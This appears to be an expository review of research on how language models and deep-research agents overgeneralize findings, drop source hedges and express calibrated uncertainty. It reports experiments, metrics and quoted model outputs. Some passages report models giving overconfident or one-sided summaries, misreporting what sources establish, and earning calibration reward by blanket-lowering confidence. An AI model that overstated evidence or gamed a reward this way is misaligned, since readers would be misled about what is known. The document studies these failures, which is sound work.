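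The wording of the question also matters. When asked which of two approaches was more promising, agents tended to choose one and drop the qualifications that made the choice less clear. They sometimes generalized from a single finding to the whole topic when asked for an overview.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

Two of the paper's authors scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. The judge's scores were within one point of the first annotator's on 93 percent of the conclusions, and the two annotators' scores were within one point of each other on 96 percent.

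Agreement was weaker on whether a conclusion scored 3 or more, the cutoff used for the headline percentages. Of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, the first annotator scored 62 percent the same way and thought the other 38 percent needed at most an added caveat. The percentages in the table may therefore be too high, though the judge could also have missed some conclusions that a person would flag.

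Average scores from different judges show a similar problem.

| Judge | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put the three systems in the same order, so that ranking is fairly secure, but the size of the differences is not. GPT-5 scored Luna lower and Gemini higher than the annotator did, so its gap between them was 1.33 points rather than the annotator's 0.75. The comparison covers only these three systems, so it can't confirm that Luna and Sol are better than the two Claude models. That result depends on an OpenAI judge scoring OpenAI's own models.

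SmoothScore also does not measure truth. The judge considers only the documents the report cites, so a false conclusion can score 1 if the sources contain the same error, as they would with the misprinted date of Marsk's field guide. A report could also score well by citing only sources that agree with it. A true conclusion can score 5 if the cited documents don't establish it.

The score also doesn't separate missing hedges from excess scope. A 3 could mean that the report should have written "may" or that it should have named the only setting where the method was tested. The rubric penalizes only conclusions that are too strong, not needless hedges. "This method may help in some settings" would probably score 1 even if every source found that it helped in all of them. SmoothScore is therefore closer to hedge recall than to hedge precision, as those terms are used for biographies.

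### Do the systems read what they cite?

A system can't report a source's limitations if it never received the text that states them. On ResearcherBench, Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. It opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and for 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the cited documents. The Claude models fetched even fewer full pages, but their search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't tell how much text the models had received.

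Snippets and abstracts may also give the most confident version of a finding. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open-weight OpenAI model read about 14,000 articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each section stated the main result. The discussion section made the weakest claim in every journal except the two for the humanities and the social sciences. An agent that reads only abstracts would tend to miss the most cautious account of a result. Thelwall used one model and one publisher and did not compare the ratings with human ones, so reliance on abstracts is a plausible reason that some reports leave out their sources' hedges, but the study is not direct evidence of this.

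QUEST opened 74 percent of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, yet 55 percent of its conclusions scored 3 or more, so opening more pages isn't always enough. A separate model reads each page and gives the model that writes the report only a summary and the passages relevant to a stated goal. If the goal is to find evidence that a method works, the reading model may leave out the passages about when the method fails.

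To test whether access to the documents was the problem, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. For some versions, the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with web search turned off. For some versions, they were told to state the conditions under which a result was shown, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly warranted it. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

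| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes lowered the share by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the instructions alone lowered it by about 4 percentage points, the documents alone by 6, and both together by 17. For Sonnet 5, the instructions alone lowered it by about 17 points, the documents alone by 10, and both together by 36.

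This makes sense if each change supplies something the other lacks. A model told to state the conditions of a result can't do so if its snippet reports only that one method beat another. It can leave the result out or add a vague "may", but it can't specify, for instance, that the comparison used only small models. With the full paper it can find that detail, but without the instruction it may still leave it out to keep the conclusion simple.

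One set of rewritten conclusions shows the difference between a vague hedge and a specific one. The question was whether a type of model could be redesigned to process video and audio as efficiently as text. With web search, Luna presented one combination of techniques as the more promising approach (score 4). With the documents, it wrote that models "may" need a similar redesign (score 3). With both, it described a likely approach based on compressing the inputs, but added that the evidence did not settle whether the compressed version could stay small enough (score 1).

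Other repairs contained no hedge. Luna first wrote that a model learning new tasks should protect its old knowledge softly and never permanently freeze parts of itself. The sources contained evidence that freezing could work, so the conclusion scored 4. The version written with both documents and instructions listed freezing as one of several options and scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often each kind of repair occurs.

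The experiment probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the instructions covered much the same things that the judge checked, and the scoring did not penalize unnecessary hedging. However, the reports contained only slightly fewer main conclusions than the originals and were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

### Instructions that made little difference or backfired

Models can overgeneralize a text's conclusions even when it is the only text they have to read. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models from 2023 to early 2025, using 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category, changed a finding from the past to the present tense, or recommended an action.

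In one case, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week limit.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles on this measure, so some broadening is avoidable even in a short text. The measure is strict, though, because changing "coffee did not increase" irregular heartbeats to "does not increase" them counts as a broader claim, and many readers would barely notice the difference.

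Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to add a broad conclusion that was not in the medical abstract they were summarizing. The table shows how many of 100 summaries did this.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |

The warning did not specify which details the models should preserve. The instructions that helped Luna and Sonnet 5 were more specific, which may be why they worked, but those models were also much newer.

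Specific instructions don't always work either. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models passages that disagreed on a controversial question and asked for a three-paragraph report on its main subject. One version of the prompt didn't mention hedging, a second told the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third added detailed rules about when to do so. The metric splits a report into atomic claims and compares each with every passage. A claim is in conflict if at least one passage supports it and at least one contradicts it:

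conflict count = claims in conflict ÷ all claims

For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figure was 51 percent with no instruction and 50 percent with either the short or the detailed instruction. For Qwen3-32B, it was 54 percent with no instruction, 52 percent with the short one and 56 percent with the detailed one.

This seems to contradict the experiment with Luna and Sonnet 5, since these models also had the documents and clear instructions. Part of the difference may come from how the metric splits claims. In the Marsk example, one obituary said she died in 1989 and another said 1990. "She died in 1989 or 1990" is one claim, and both obituaries support it. "One obituary gives 1989, but another gives 1990" is just as honest, but a splitter may turn it into two claims, and the other obituary would appear to contradict each one. Liu and colleagues suspect that their detailed instructions produced more sentences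 of this second kind, but they did not test this. SmoothScore avoids the problem by keeping the whole passage together.

The metric also gives little credit for a word such as "probably". If one passage says that cats understand human emotions and another says that they don't, the second still contradicts "cats probably understand human emotions". A report lowers its count mainly by including both sides in a single claim. The result therefore shows that the models rarely responded in the way the metric rewards, but they may still have followed the instruction to hedge in other ways.

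In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims the sources disputed and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose to 89.0 percent, compared with 86.8 percent with only a general instruction to weigh the evidence and 84.9 percent with neither. Three other models gained less. The test didn't measure hedging, but it suggests that telling a model which claims are disputed improves its answers more than a general instruction to weigh the evidence.

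### A cautious tone and a one-sided answer

An answer can sound cautious and still omit evidence that would give the reader reason to doubt it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested this in August 2025 with 168 questions on disputed subjects. A judge model labeled each statement as supporting the view implied by the question, opposing it, or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included both supporting and opposing statements. The judge model also rated the confidence of each answer as a whole from 1 to 5, and one-sided answers rated 5 counted as overconfident.

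| Deep research system | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 15% |
| YouChat | 63% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini | 80% | 11% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count these systems' low rate of overconfidence as a relative strength. That is generous, because a one-sided answer isn't labeled overconfident if it scores 4 for confidence instead of 5. Copilot almost always gave one side and never sounded fully certain about it. A softer tone is a general warning, like a blanket caveat, but it doesn't show the reader the other side's evidence.

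The wording of the questions encouraged some of this one-sidedness. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and an answer that only gave reasons would be one-sided. A careful writer would still mention that the premise is disputed.

The same mismatch can occur within a sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overbroad conclusions often contained words such as "suggests" or "may". In one example, the abstract reported that patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" that enoxaparin is more effective after such operations. The hedge casts doubt on the result as a whole. A program that counted hedges would score the sentence as cautious, even though it omits that the result covered only osteoarthritis patients and only 90 days.

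#### Attaching a confidence score to each claim

Confidence scores could make the doubtful parts of a report easier to find. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, describe an agent that divides a topic into sections and smaller questions, searches for evidence on each, and updates a confidence score as it reads. The score is meant to reflect how well the evidence found so far supports a claim, which distinguishes it from intrinsic confidence. Scores appear next to individual claims in the finished report, and Yuan and colleagues treat those above 6 as high and those below 4 as low.

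In Yuan and colleagues' example, a report on three investors, claims that Duan Yongping avoids businesses he doesn't understand and never borrows to invest each score 8, while several claims about Charlie Munger's methods score 3, so a reader would know which section to check first. But the scores don't clearly match the strength of the evidence. Yuan and colleagues write that the agent gives higher scores to claims backed by objective evidence such as figures, yet a precise figure for Coca-Cola's share of Warren Buffett's portfolio scores 3, while a sentence praising the "simplicity" and "integrity" of Duan's strategy scores 8.

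One possible reason appears in the record of the agent's search. While researching Duan's principles, the agent raised its confidence from 3 to 8 after opening a document, even though the document contained only the headline already visible in the search results.

Yuan and colleagues tested calibration only on questions with known answers, not on the scores in reports. Their system's normalized calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. Their abstract says that the system significantly increases user trust, but they describe no study of users, and more trust would be an improvement only if the scores were well calibrated. The introduction in the example also has no scores, although it combines findings about all three investors into general conclusions, where smoothing is most likely.

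## Can rewritten training answers move hedges to the doubtful claims?

Rewritten training answers can move hedges to the doubtful claims to some extent. Models trained on them hedge on many more of the facts they can't reliably get right, and a larger share of their hedges are justified. But they also stop stating many facts they could get right, and most of their new hedges give no answer ("I am not sure when she was born") instead of qualifying one ("probably born in 1911"). Other methods produce qualified claims, but researchers have tested them mainly on answers that make a single claim.

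### How LoGU builds its examples

With a prompt alone, the model has to identify its own doubtful claims. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues find the wrong claims in advance and build training answers that hedge them. They start with answers from the model they want to train. GPT-4o splits each answer into atomic claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia or a web search.

Suppose the model wrote the unhedged biography of Elin Marsk, with seven correct claims and three wrong ones. GPT-4o finds that the sources refute 1911 as her birth year and support Uppsala as her university. It then rewrites some of the claims in two opposite ways, which gives two sets of claims, and turns each set into a flowing text.

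| Version | Birth year (wrong) | University (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | She was born in 1911 | She studied at Uppsala |
| Good | I am not sure when she was born | She studied at Uppsala |
| Bad | She was born in 1911 | I am not sure where she studied |

The training has two stages. The first, fine-tuning, continues training an existing model on about 38,000 good versions so that it becomes more likely to write similar answers. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same question to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Yang and colleagues use about 24,000 pairs, which match the good version with the original, the original with the bad version, or the good version with the bad one. In the Marsk example, the last kind of pair teaches the model to give up 1911 and keep Uppsala.

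The good versions don't hedge every error. To keep them readable, Yang and colleagues aim for gaps to make up 20 percent of the claims, which limits how many refuted claims they convert:

claims converted = the smaller of (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × supported claims and all refuted claims

With seven supported claims, the limit is 1.75, so only one or two of the three errors in the Marsk biography would become gaps, and the good version would leave out the rest. Mistral-7B's original biographies averaged 17.7 correct claims and 27.9 wrong ones. At those averages, a good version would contain about four gaps and leave out more than 20 errors without mentioning them, so it would teach the model to omit claims as well as to hedge.

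The bad versions are similarly lopsided. They keep all the wrong claims, turn some of the correct ones into gaps and drop the rest. A model could therefore learn to prefer the good version because its plain claims are true, without learning much about where to put hedges.

The rewriting also introduces mistakes. One published training example states that Queen Suthida of Thailand received the title of queen consort, then adds, "I do not know what her specific royal title is." Another hedges on whether Leibniz made significant contributions to diplomacy, although he worked as a diplomat. Training on examples like these teaches a model to hedge claims that are true or that it has just made.

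### Are more of the hedges justified?

The table shows hedge precision for the two models that Yang and colleagues trained. "Best prompt" is the highest result among the simple instruction, the two kinds of examples and the draft-and-revise prompt described earlier. The first column of figures is calculated from the accuracy of the original answers.

| Model and questions | Original claims that were wrong | Simple prompt | Best prompt | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and DPO |
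|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 61.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 13.8% | 29.9% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| Mistral-7B, WildHallu | 28.5% | 48.6% | 57.3% | 51.1% | 61.8% |
| Llama3-8B, biographies | 48.1% | 65.4% | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-8B, LongFact | 14.5% | 30.4% | 42.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B, WildHallu | 25.6% | 45.8% | 48.6% | 44.6% | 52.8% |

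The full training did best in every row, but it beat the best prompt by only 2 to 12 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone was no better than the best prompt on WildHallu. DPO alone had lower precision than the full training on all three sets of questions for both models.

The trained Mistral model's hedges beat random placement by more on LongFact than on biographies, although their precision was lower on LongFact (54.6 percent, against 80.7 percent on biographies). If the error rate of the original answers is used as a rough base rate, randomly placed hedges would reach about 61 percent precision on biographies and 14 percent on LongFact. The trained model's precision is 1.3 times the base rate on biographies and about four times the base rate on LongFact, where the simple prompt had already reached about twice the base rate.

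These base rates are rough because LoGU checks plain claims as written but judges hedged ones by the model's answers to short questions. The trained model also writes different biographies, with a different mix of easy and hard claims. If it answers a short question with "I'm not sure" and this counts as a failure, training could raise precision without improving where the model places hedges.

The gains carried over to ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that weren't in the training data. Precision there rose from 60.7 percent with the simple prompt to 68.9 percent for Mistral, and from 51.7 to 55.2 percent for Llama.

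Yang and colleagues also trained Llama on examples made from Mistral's answers, which marked Mistral's errors instead of Llama's. After both stages, Llama's precision was 2 to 3 points lower on all three sets than with its own examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs examples that reflect the model's own uncertainty, but the difference is small. Either the two models make many of the same errors, or much of the training teaches a model which kinds of claims tend to be wrong, such as exact dates, rather than which facts it lacks.

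### What the answers lose

A model can also improve its accuracy by saying less. The counts below are averages per answer for Mistral-7B.

| Questions | Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | None | 28.4 | 4.55 | – |
| LongFact | Fine-tuning and DPO | 21.8 | 2.09 | 5.35 |
| Biographies | None | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Biographies | Fine-tuning and DPO | 12.3 | 6.54 | 6.32 |
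| WildHallu | None | 20.8 | 8.31 | – |
| WildHallu | Fine-tuning and DPO | 18.9 | 3.49 | 4.50 |

On LongFact, the trained model made about 2.5 fewer errors per answer but 6.6 fewer correct claims, so it lost nearly three correct claims for every error it avoided. If the 54.6 percent precision applies to all 5.35 uncertain claims, about 2.4 of them concerned facts that the model could have supplied. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the answers stayed about as long and had a similar number of claims, but that count includes the uncertain ones. A reader learns much less from "I am not sure when she was born" than from a correct date.

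The trade-off was much better on biographies, where the model lost 5.4 correct claims and avoided about 21 errors. But hedging explains only part of that improvement. The model made about 27 fewer plain claims and added only 6.3 hedged ones, so it dropped most of those claims rather than hedging them, as one would expect after training on examples that omit most errors.

Yang and colleagues deliberately treat uncertainty as all or nothing, and their instructions for rewriting claims favor phrases such as "I am not sure when". Some rewritten claims still mention the original claim, as in "it is unclear whether Chief Jones is a respected figure", but they usually leave out a date, place or name. For Marsk, omitting the year avoids giving the wrong one but leaves the reader with no date to check.

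The wording used to mark a gap in a model's knowledge can also mislead readers. In an answer about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, the original Mistral model named the wrong parents. The trained model wrote, "The identity of his parents remains uncertain." A reader could think the novels leave the question open, when the uncertainty was only the model's. The instructions list "It is uncertain" and "There is no information about" as suitable phrases, so the training data contains the same ambiguity.

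The same answer still hedges a correct claim. It correctly gives Aegon's birth year as 27 BC, then adds that the model is not sure exactly when he was born.

Another option is to keep the doubtful text and label it. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) tests this on mathematics, medicine and computer code, using training examples that label the first wrong step and everything after it "Uncertain". Readers still get the full answer, and the unlabelled part is more accurate than an ordinary answer. But the label is less specific than a targeted hedge because it covers all the later steps together. The researchers didn't test it on biographies, where a model could keep adding claims labelled "Uncertain" without limit.

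### More hedges on unknown facts, fewer known facts stated

LoGU reports hedge precision but not recall. In UNCLE, Yang and colleagues measure both. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets of equal size, each time with fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first dataset contained LoGU's long answers, the second contained short trivia answers, and the third mixed 70 percent long and 30 percent short answers.

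The table shows how Llama did on UNCLE's paragraphs. The shares of known facts hedged are calculated from the published results.

| Training | Unknown facts hedged (recall) | Known facts hedged | Hedge precision | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 1.12% | 1% | 41.2% | 81.6% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 9% | 48.4% | 73.7% |
| Mixed | 34.2% | 17% | 56.1% | 65.7% |
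| Long answers | 40.7% | 17% | 59.6% | 57.6% |

About 38 percent of the facts were unknown to Llama, so the prompted model's precision was barely above chance. After training on long answers, Llama hedged unknown facts more than twice as often as known ones. Mistral showed a similar pattern. Its recall rose from 2.2 to 37.8 percent, and its precision rose from 46.7 to 59.6 percent, compared with a base rate of 42 percent.

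Out of every 100 facts, the Llama model trained on long answers hedged about 15 more of the unknown ones than the prompted model did, but correctly stated about 15 fewer of the known ones. Expression Accuracy gives equal credit for both, so it rose only from 50.7 to 51.1 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an unhedged error is than a missing fact.

Unnecessary hedging explains only about two-thirds of the drop in known facts stated correctly. In the other cases, the model either stated the fact wrongly or left it out, and UNCLE scores both the same way. Omission seems a likely cause, since LoGU's examples teach the model to leave facts out. It would also help explain why accuracy among the facts counted as unhedged fell from 58.0 to 51.5 percent, even though moving unknown facts out of that group should have raised it.

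The training improved recall more than precision. With Llama, the ten-example prompt described earlier reached 64.0 percent precision, higher than any of the trained versions, but it hedged only 12.5 percent of the unknown facts. A model that hedges more often has to hedge less obvious cases, so lower precision doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model is worse at telling known facts from unknown ones.

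#### Short answers don't teach a model to hedge paragraphs

Training on short answers raised Llama's recall to 38.6 percent on short questions but only to 13.4 percent in paragraphs. Training on long answers raised it to 71.3 percent on short questions and 40.7 percent in paragraphs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to handle several facts at once can also handle the easier case of a single fact.

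The two kinds of examples also define missing knowledge differently. For the short answers, Yang and colleagues had the model try each trivia question ten times and taught it to say that it didn't know unless all ten answers were right. UNCLE counts a fact as known if at least one answer out of five is right. A model that learned the stricter rule would lose precision by hedging facts it gets right only some of the time. The stricter rule can't explain the model's low recall in paragraphs, though, because it also calls for hedging most of the facts that UNCLE counts as unknown.

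Mistral's Expression Accuracy in paragraphs rose at first and then fell as Yang and colleagues increased the share of long answers in its training mixture.

### Training on hedges that match the model's confidence

LoGU's examples depend on fact-checking and contain only unhedged claims and admitted gaps in knowledge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which gives each claim a hedge that matches the model's own confidence, without needing a set of correct answers.

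The model answers each question ten times. The researchers then choose a hedge for each answer based on how many of the other nine do not contradict it. For example, if a model names Uppsala as Marsk's university five times, Stockholm three times and Lund twice, each Uppsala answer is consistent with four of the others, each Stockholm answer with two and each Lund answer with one.

| Answer | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
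|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | "Possible" |
| Stockholm | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | "Unlikely" |
| Lund | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | "Almost impossible" |

All ten hedged answers go into the fine-tuning data, so the model learns to vary the hedge without changing how often it gives each answer. The hedge can be part of the sentence ("It is possible that she studied at Uppsala") or follow it ("She studied at Uppsala. It is possible.").

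On questions about obscure facts, hedges within the sentence raised the faithfulness score, cMFG, from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 for three models. Prompting reached at most 0.59. Hedging every claim with "about even" would score 0.75 by the earlier calculation, so these scores alone don't prove that the hedges followed the models' confidence. But the best-documented model, OLMo 2 13B, used hedges from across the whole scale rather than one blanket hedge. Its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points on three sets of questions.

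Some of the wording would be strange in a biography. OLMo labeled its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54 percent of the obscure questions. One sampled answer reads, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Low agreement between answers means the model can't reliably name the film's director, but the sentence sounds like evidence that Michell didn't direct it. An answer stating that the director is unknown to the model would be clearer.

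The researchers did not test the method on text with several claims. At least 98 percent of the answers in their training data made a single claim, so they skipped the step of splitting answers into claims. Their full procedure includes that step and could in principle give each claim in a biography its own hedge.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues later tested the method on ten datasets in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). They used cMFG*, the version of the score that allows for a narrow range of confidence. The method raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55 to 38 percent. The hedges and sentence structures also became repetitive, especially in longer texts. Liu and colleagues write that the method works mainly on questions similar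 to its training data. Their own results don't clearly show this, since Llama gained 0.15 on mathematics and only 0.09 on the kind of question it was trained on.

### Adding hedges after the answer is finished

A system can also leave the model unchanged and edit its answer afterwards. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the model answers a question 20 times. Software groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If 12 of the 20 agree, the initial confidence is 0.6. The system then adjusts this figure using questions with known answers. If answers to those questions with a confidence of 0.6 are right 45 percent of the time, the adjusted confidence is about 0.45.

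To put the number into words, the system uses a list of hedges that three judge models have rated for how confident they sound. It gives the five hedges rated closest to the number to another language model, which rewrites the answer. When the researchers gave that model only the target confidence, its wording followed the target much less closely.

Expected calibration error fell by 45 to 59 percent on three sets of questions when the system started from agreement between answers. But the earlier example of blanket hedging showed that this error can fall even if the hedges don't separate right answers from wrong ones. An adjustment learned from a different set of questions sometimes worked better than one learned from the same set. The researchers attribute this to a stronger correction for a shared bias, which suggests that part of the gain came from a general change in tone.

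The prompts asked for at most one sentence, and each answer received one confidence estimate, so this method is also untested on text with several claims. To use it on a biography, researchers would have to estimate confidence for each claim and keep the rewriting model from moving a hedge to the wrong claim.

Liu and colleagues come closer to this by training a model to give each sentence a better confidence score, then having another model add the hedges. The rewriting lost little information, since average cMFG* went from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and stayed at 0.83 for Qwen. The test included longer mathematical answers but not biographies. A sentence with three claims would still get only one score.

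In LoGU, Yang and colleagues compared their training method with adding hedges to finished biographies and other long answers. To add the hedges, they estimated Mistral-7B's confidence in each atomic claim and had GPT-4 rewrite the least confident 10 percent to express uncertainty. With semantic entropy as the estimate, hedge precision on biographies was 83.1 percent, higher than the trained model's 80.7 percent, although Yang and colleagues write that training did better on all three datasets. The trained model had higher precision on LongFact, by 54.6 to 36.3 percent, and on WildHallu, by 61.8 to 53.1 percent.

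The comparison on biographies isn't quite even, because the trained model expressed uncertainty in about a quarter of its claims, and high precision is easier for a system that hedges only the most doubtful 10 percent. Because 61 percent of the original claims were wrong, hedging 10 percent could cover at most about one in six errors. A lower threshold for hedging might catch more errors, as might comparing claims directly with new answers, the method that worked best for Bouchard and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues tested neither.

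## Can rewarding calibrated confidence put hedges in the right places?

Rewarding calibrated confidence can put hedges in the right places to some extent. Small models trained this way state confidence levels that match their accuracy much more closely, and the sentences they give low confidence are more often wrong. But a model can earn much of the reward just by lowering its confidence everywhere. The three main studies described here also pool claims from many answers, so they don't show how well the trained models pick out the errors within one biography.

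LoGU gives a model finished answers to imitate or prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The scoring method largely determines where the model learns to put hedges.

### Scoring a text by what its reader would predict

Band and colleagues say they were the first to train a model to word long answers so that they express calibrated confidence. They judge a paragraph by how well its reader can forecast the answers to related questions. The reader uses only the text to give each possible answer a probability. The model is calibrated for that reader if these probabilities match how often the answers are right.

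This definition is useful in practice because a doctor with calibrated forecasts can work out, before seeing any results, how often a treatment will be the wrong one.

The reward is the log score, the proper scoring rule mentioned earlier:

reward = ln(probability of the right answer)

Suppose a paragraph about Elin Marsk leaves only two candidates for her birth year, 1911 and 1914, and the model's preferred answer is right 60 percent of the time in cases like this.

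| Reader's confidence in 1911 | Reward if 1911 is right | Reward if 1914 is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |

The average score is highest when the stated confidence matches the true 60 percent. Raising the stated confidence from 60 to 99 percent adds 0.50 to the score when 1911 is right and subtracts 3.69 when it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty would get an infinite penalty, so Band and colleagues use this score for training but ECE for testing.

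One of their test prompts concerns what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The answer is the silencer. A model trained only for accuracy credited him with the Maxim machine gun and never mentioned silencers, so its reader would give the right answer no chance. The model trained for calibration put 50 percent on the Maxim gun and 25 percent each on the silencer and the machine gun, for a reward of −1.39. It still favored the wrong invention, and two of its three options overlap, but its reader learns that the silencer is possible.

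### From many drafts to one hedged paragraph

Training can't reinforce statements like "I estimate a 30% chance" if the model never writes them, so Band and colleagues begin with a step called summary distillation. Llama 2 7B writes several draft paragraphs for the same prompt, and a larger model, Claude 2, merges them into one, giving each claim a confidence level based on how many of the drafts contain it. If 90 percent of the drafts name the band Alt-J and 5 percent name Blur, the summary should reflect those shares. They then fine-tune Llama on the summaries so that it learns to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

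This step hedges individual claims according to the model's intrinsic confidence. The reinforcement learning that follows uses facts, in the form of trivia questions with known answers. For each question, the model writes a paragraph on the subject, and an automated reader forecasts the answer from it. The reader uses one model to list the possible answers in the paragraph and another to give each a probability. Because each paragraph comes with only one question, the reward depends directly on the hedges around that answer and hardly at all on those elsewhere.

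On new trivia questions, ECE was 0.17 after summary distillation and 0.11 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.37 for a version of Llama trained only for accuracy. The fully trained model was also slightly more accurate than the accuracy-only model, at 65 percent against 63. With human readers, whom Band and colleagues told to ignore what they already knew, ECE was similar, at 0.12 for the fully trained model and 0.40 for the accuracy-only model.

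Merging eight drafts to answer each question also gave an ECE of 0.11. On trivia, then, the training mostly let the model do what repeated sampling can do, but with less computation. GPT-4 reached 0.12 without any training when its prompt contained eight example summaries. Just asking it for probabilities gave an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary prompt.

### Five hundred biographies

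In the test most relevant to hedge placement, the model wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it was not trained on. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, removed subjective ones, checked the rest against Wikipedia and assigned each a confidence level based on its wording. The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows what the ECE would have been if the model had stated all the same claims with full confidence.

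| Model | Correct claims | ECE | ECE without hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for accuracy | 39.9% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B, summary distillation | 44.5% | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, with reinforcement learning added | 46.8% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 71.8% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 76.0% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The trained Llama's hedges halved its calibration error. GPT-4's hedges hardly changed its own, so most of GPT-4's lead over the untrained versions of Llama comes from making fewer mistakes. But in the trained model's biographies, stated confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 11 on trivia. The reward may explain part of this gap, since it never covered more than one fact per paragraph.

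As with the ten claims about Marsk, giving every claim 47 percent confidence would have brought the ECE close to 0. Band and colleagues check for this problem with reliability diagrams, which plot the share of correct claims at each level of stated confidence. A blanket hedge would appear as a single point, and perfect calibration across many levels as a diagonal line. On trivia, the trained model's points covered a wide range and stayed close to the diagonal. For the biographies, they claim only "non-trivial" calibration and don't report AUROC, hedge precision or hedge recall.

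The rise in accuracy began with summary distillation, even though that doesn't reward correct answers. This surprised Band and colleagues, who attribute it to a larger share of claims that were less precise but still correct. In a biography of the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco, for example, the trained model was "confident" that she had been arrested several times and imprisoned, but gave no dates or charges. The accuracy-trained model made more specific claims, including that she was on the FBI's list of ten most wanted fugitives in 1985.

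#### One hedged biography, claim by claim

Band and colleagues give the example of a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer who was born in Pretoria, South Africa, in 1944 and is known for his Toleman, Benetton and Ferrari cars. The accuracy-trained model gave his nationality as British, his birth year as 1949 and his employer as Williams, all without a hedge, while the calibrated model hedged nearly every claim.

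| Claim by the calibrated model | Stated confidence | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| He is British | "I believe" | He is South African |
| He was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren | 75% | Right about Ferrari only |
| He designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus | 50% | Right about Benetton only |
| He was born in Ireland or Scotland | "I am uncertain whether" | He was born in South Africa |
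| He won design awards, including the Loeb Award | 90% | The best-known Loeb Award is for business journalism |
| He had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars | "I am certain" | True, but vague |

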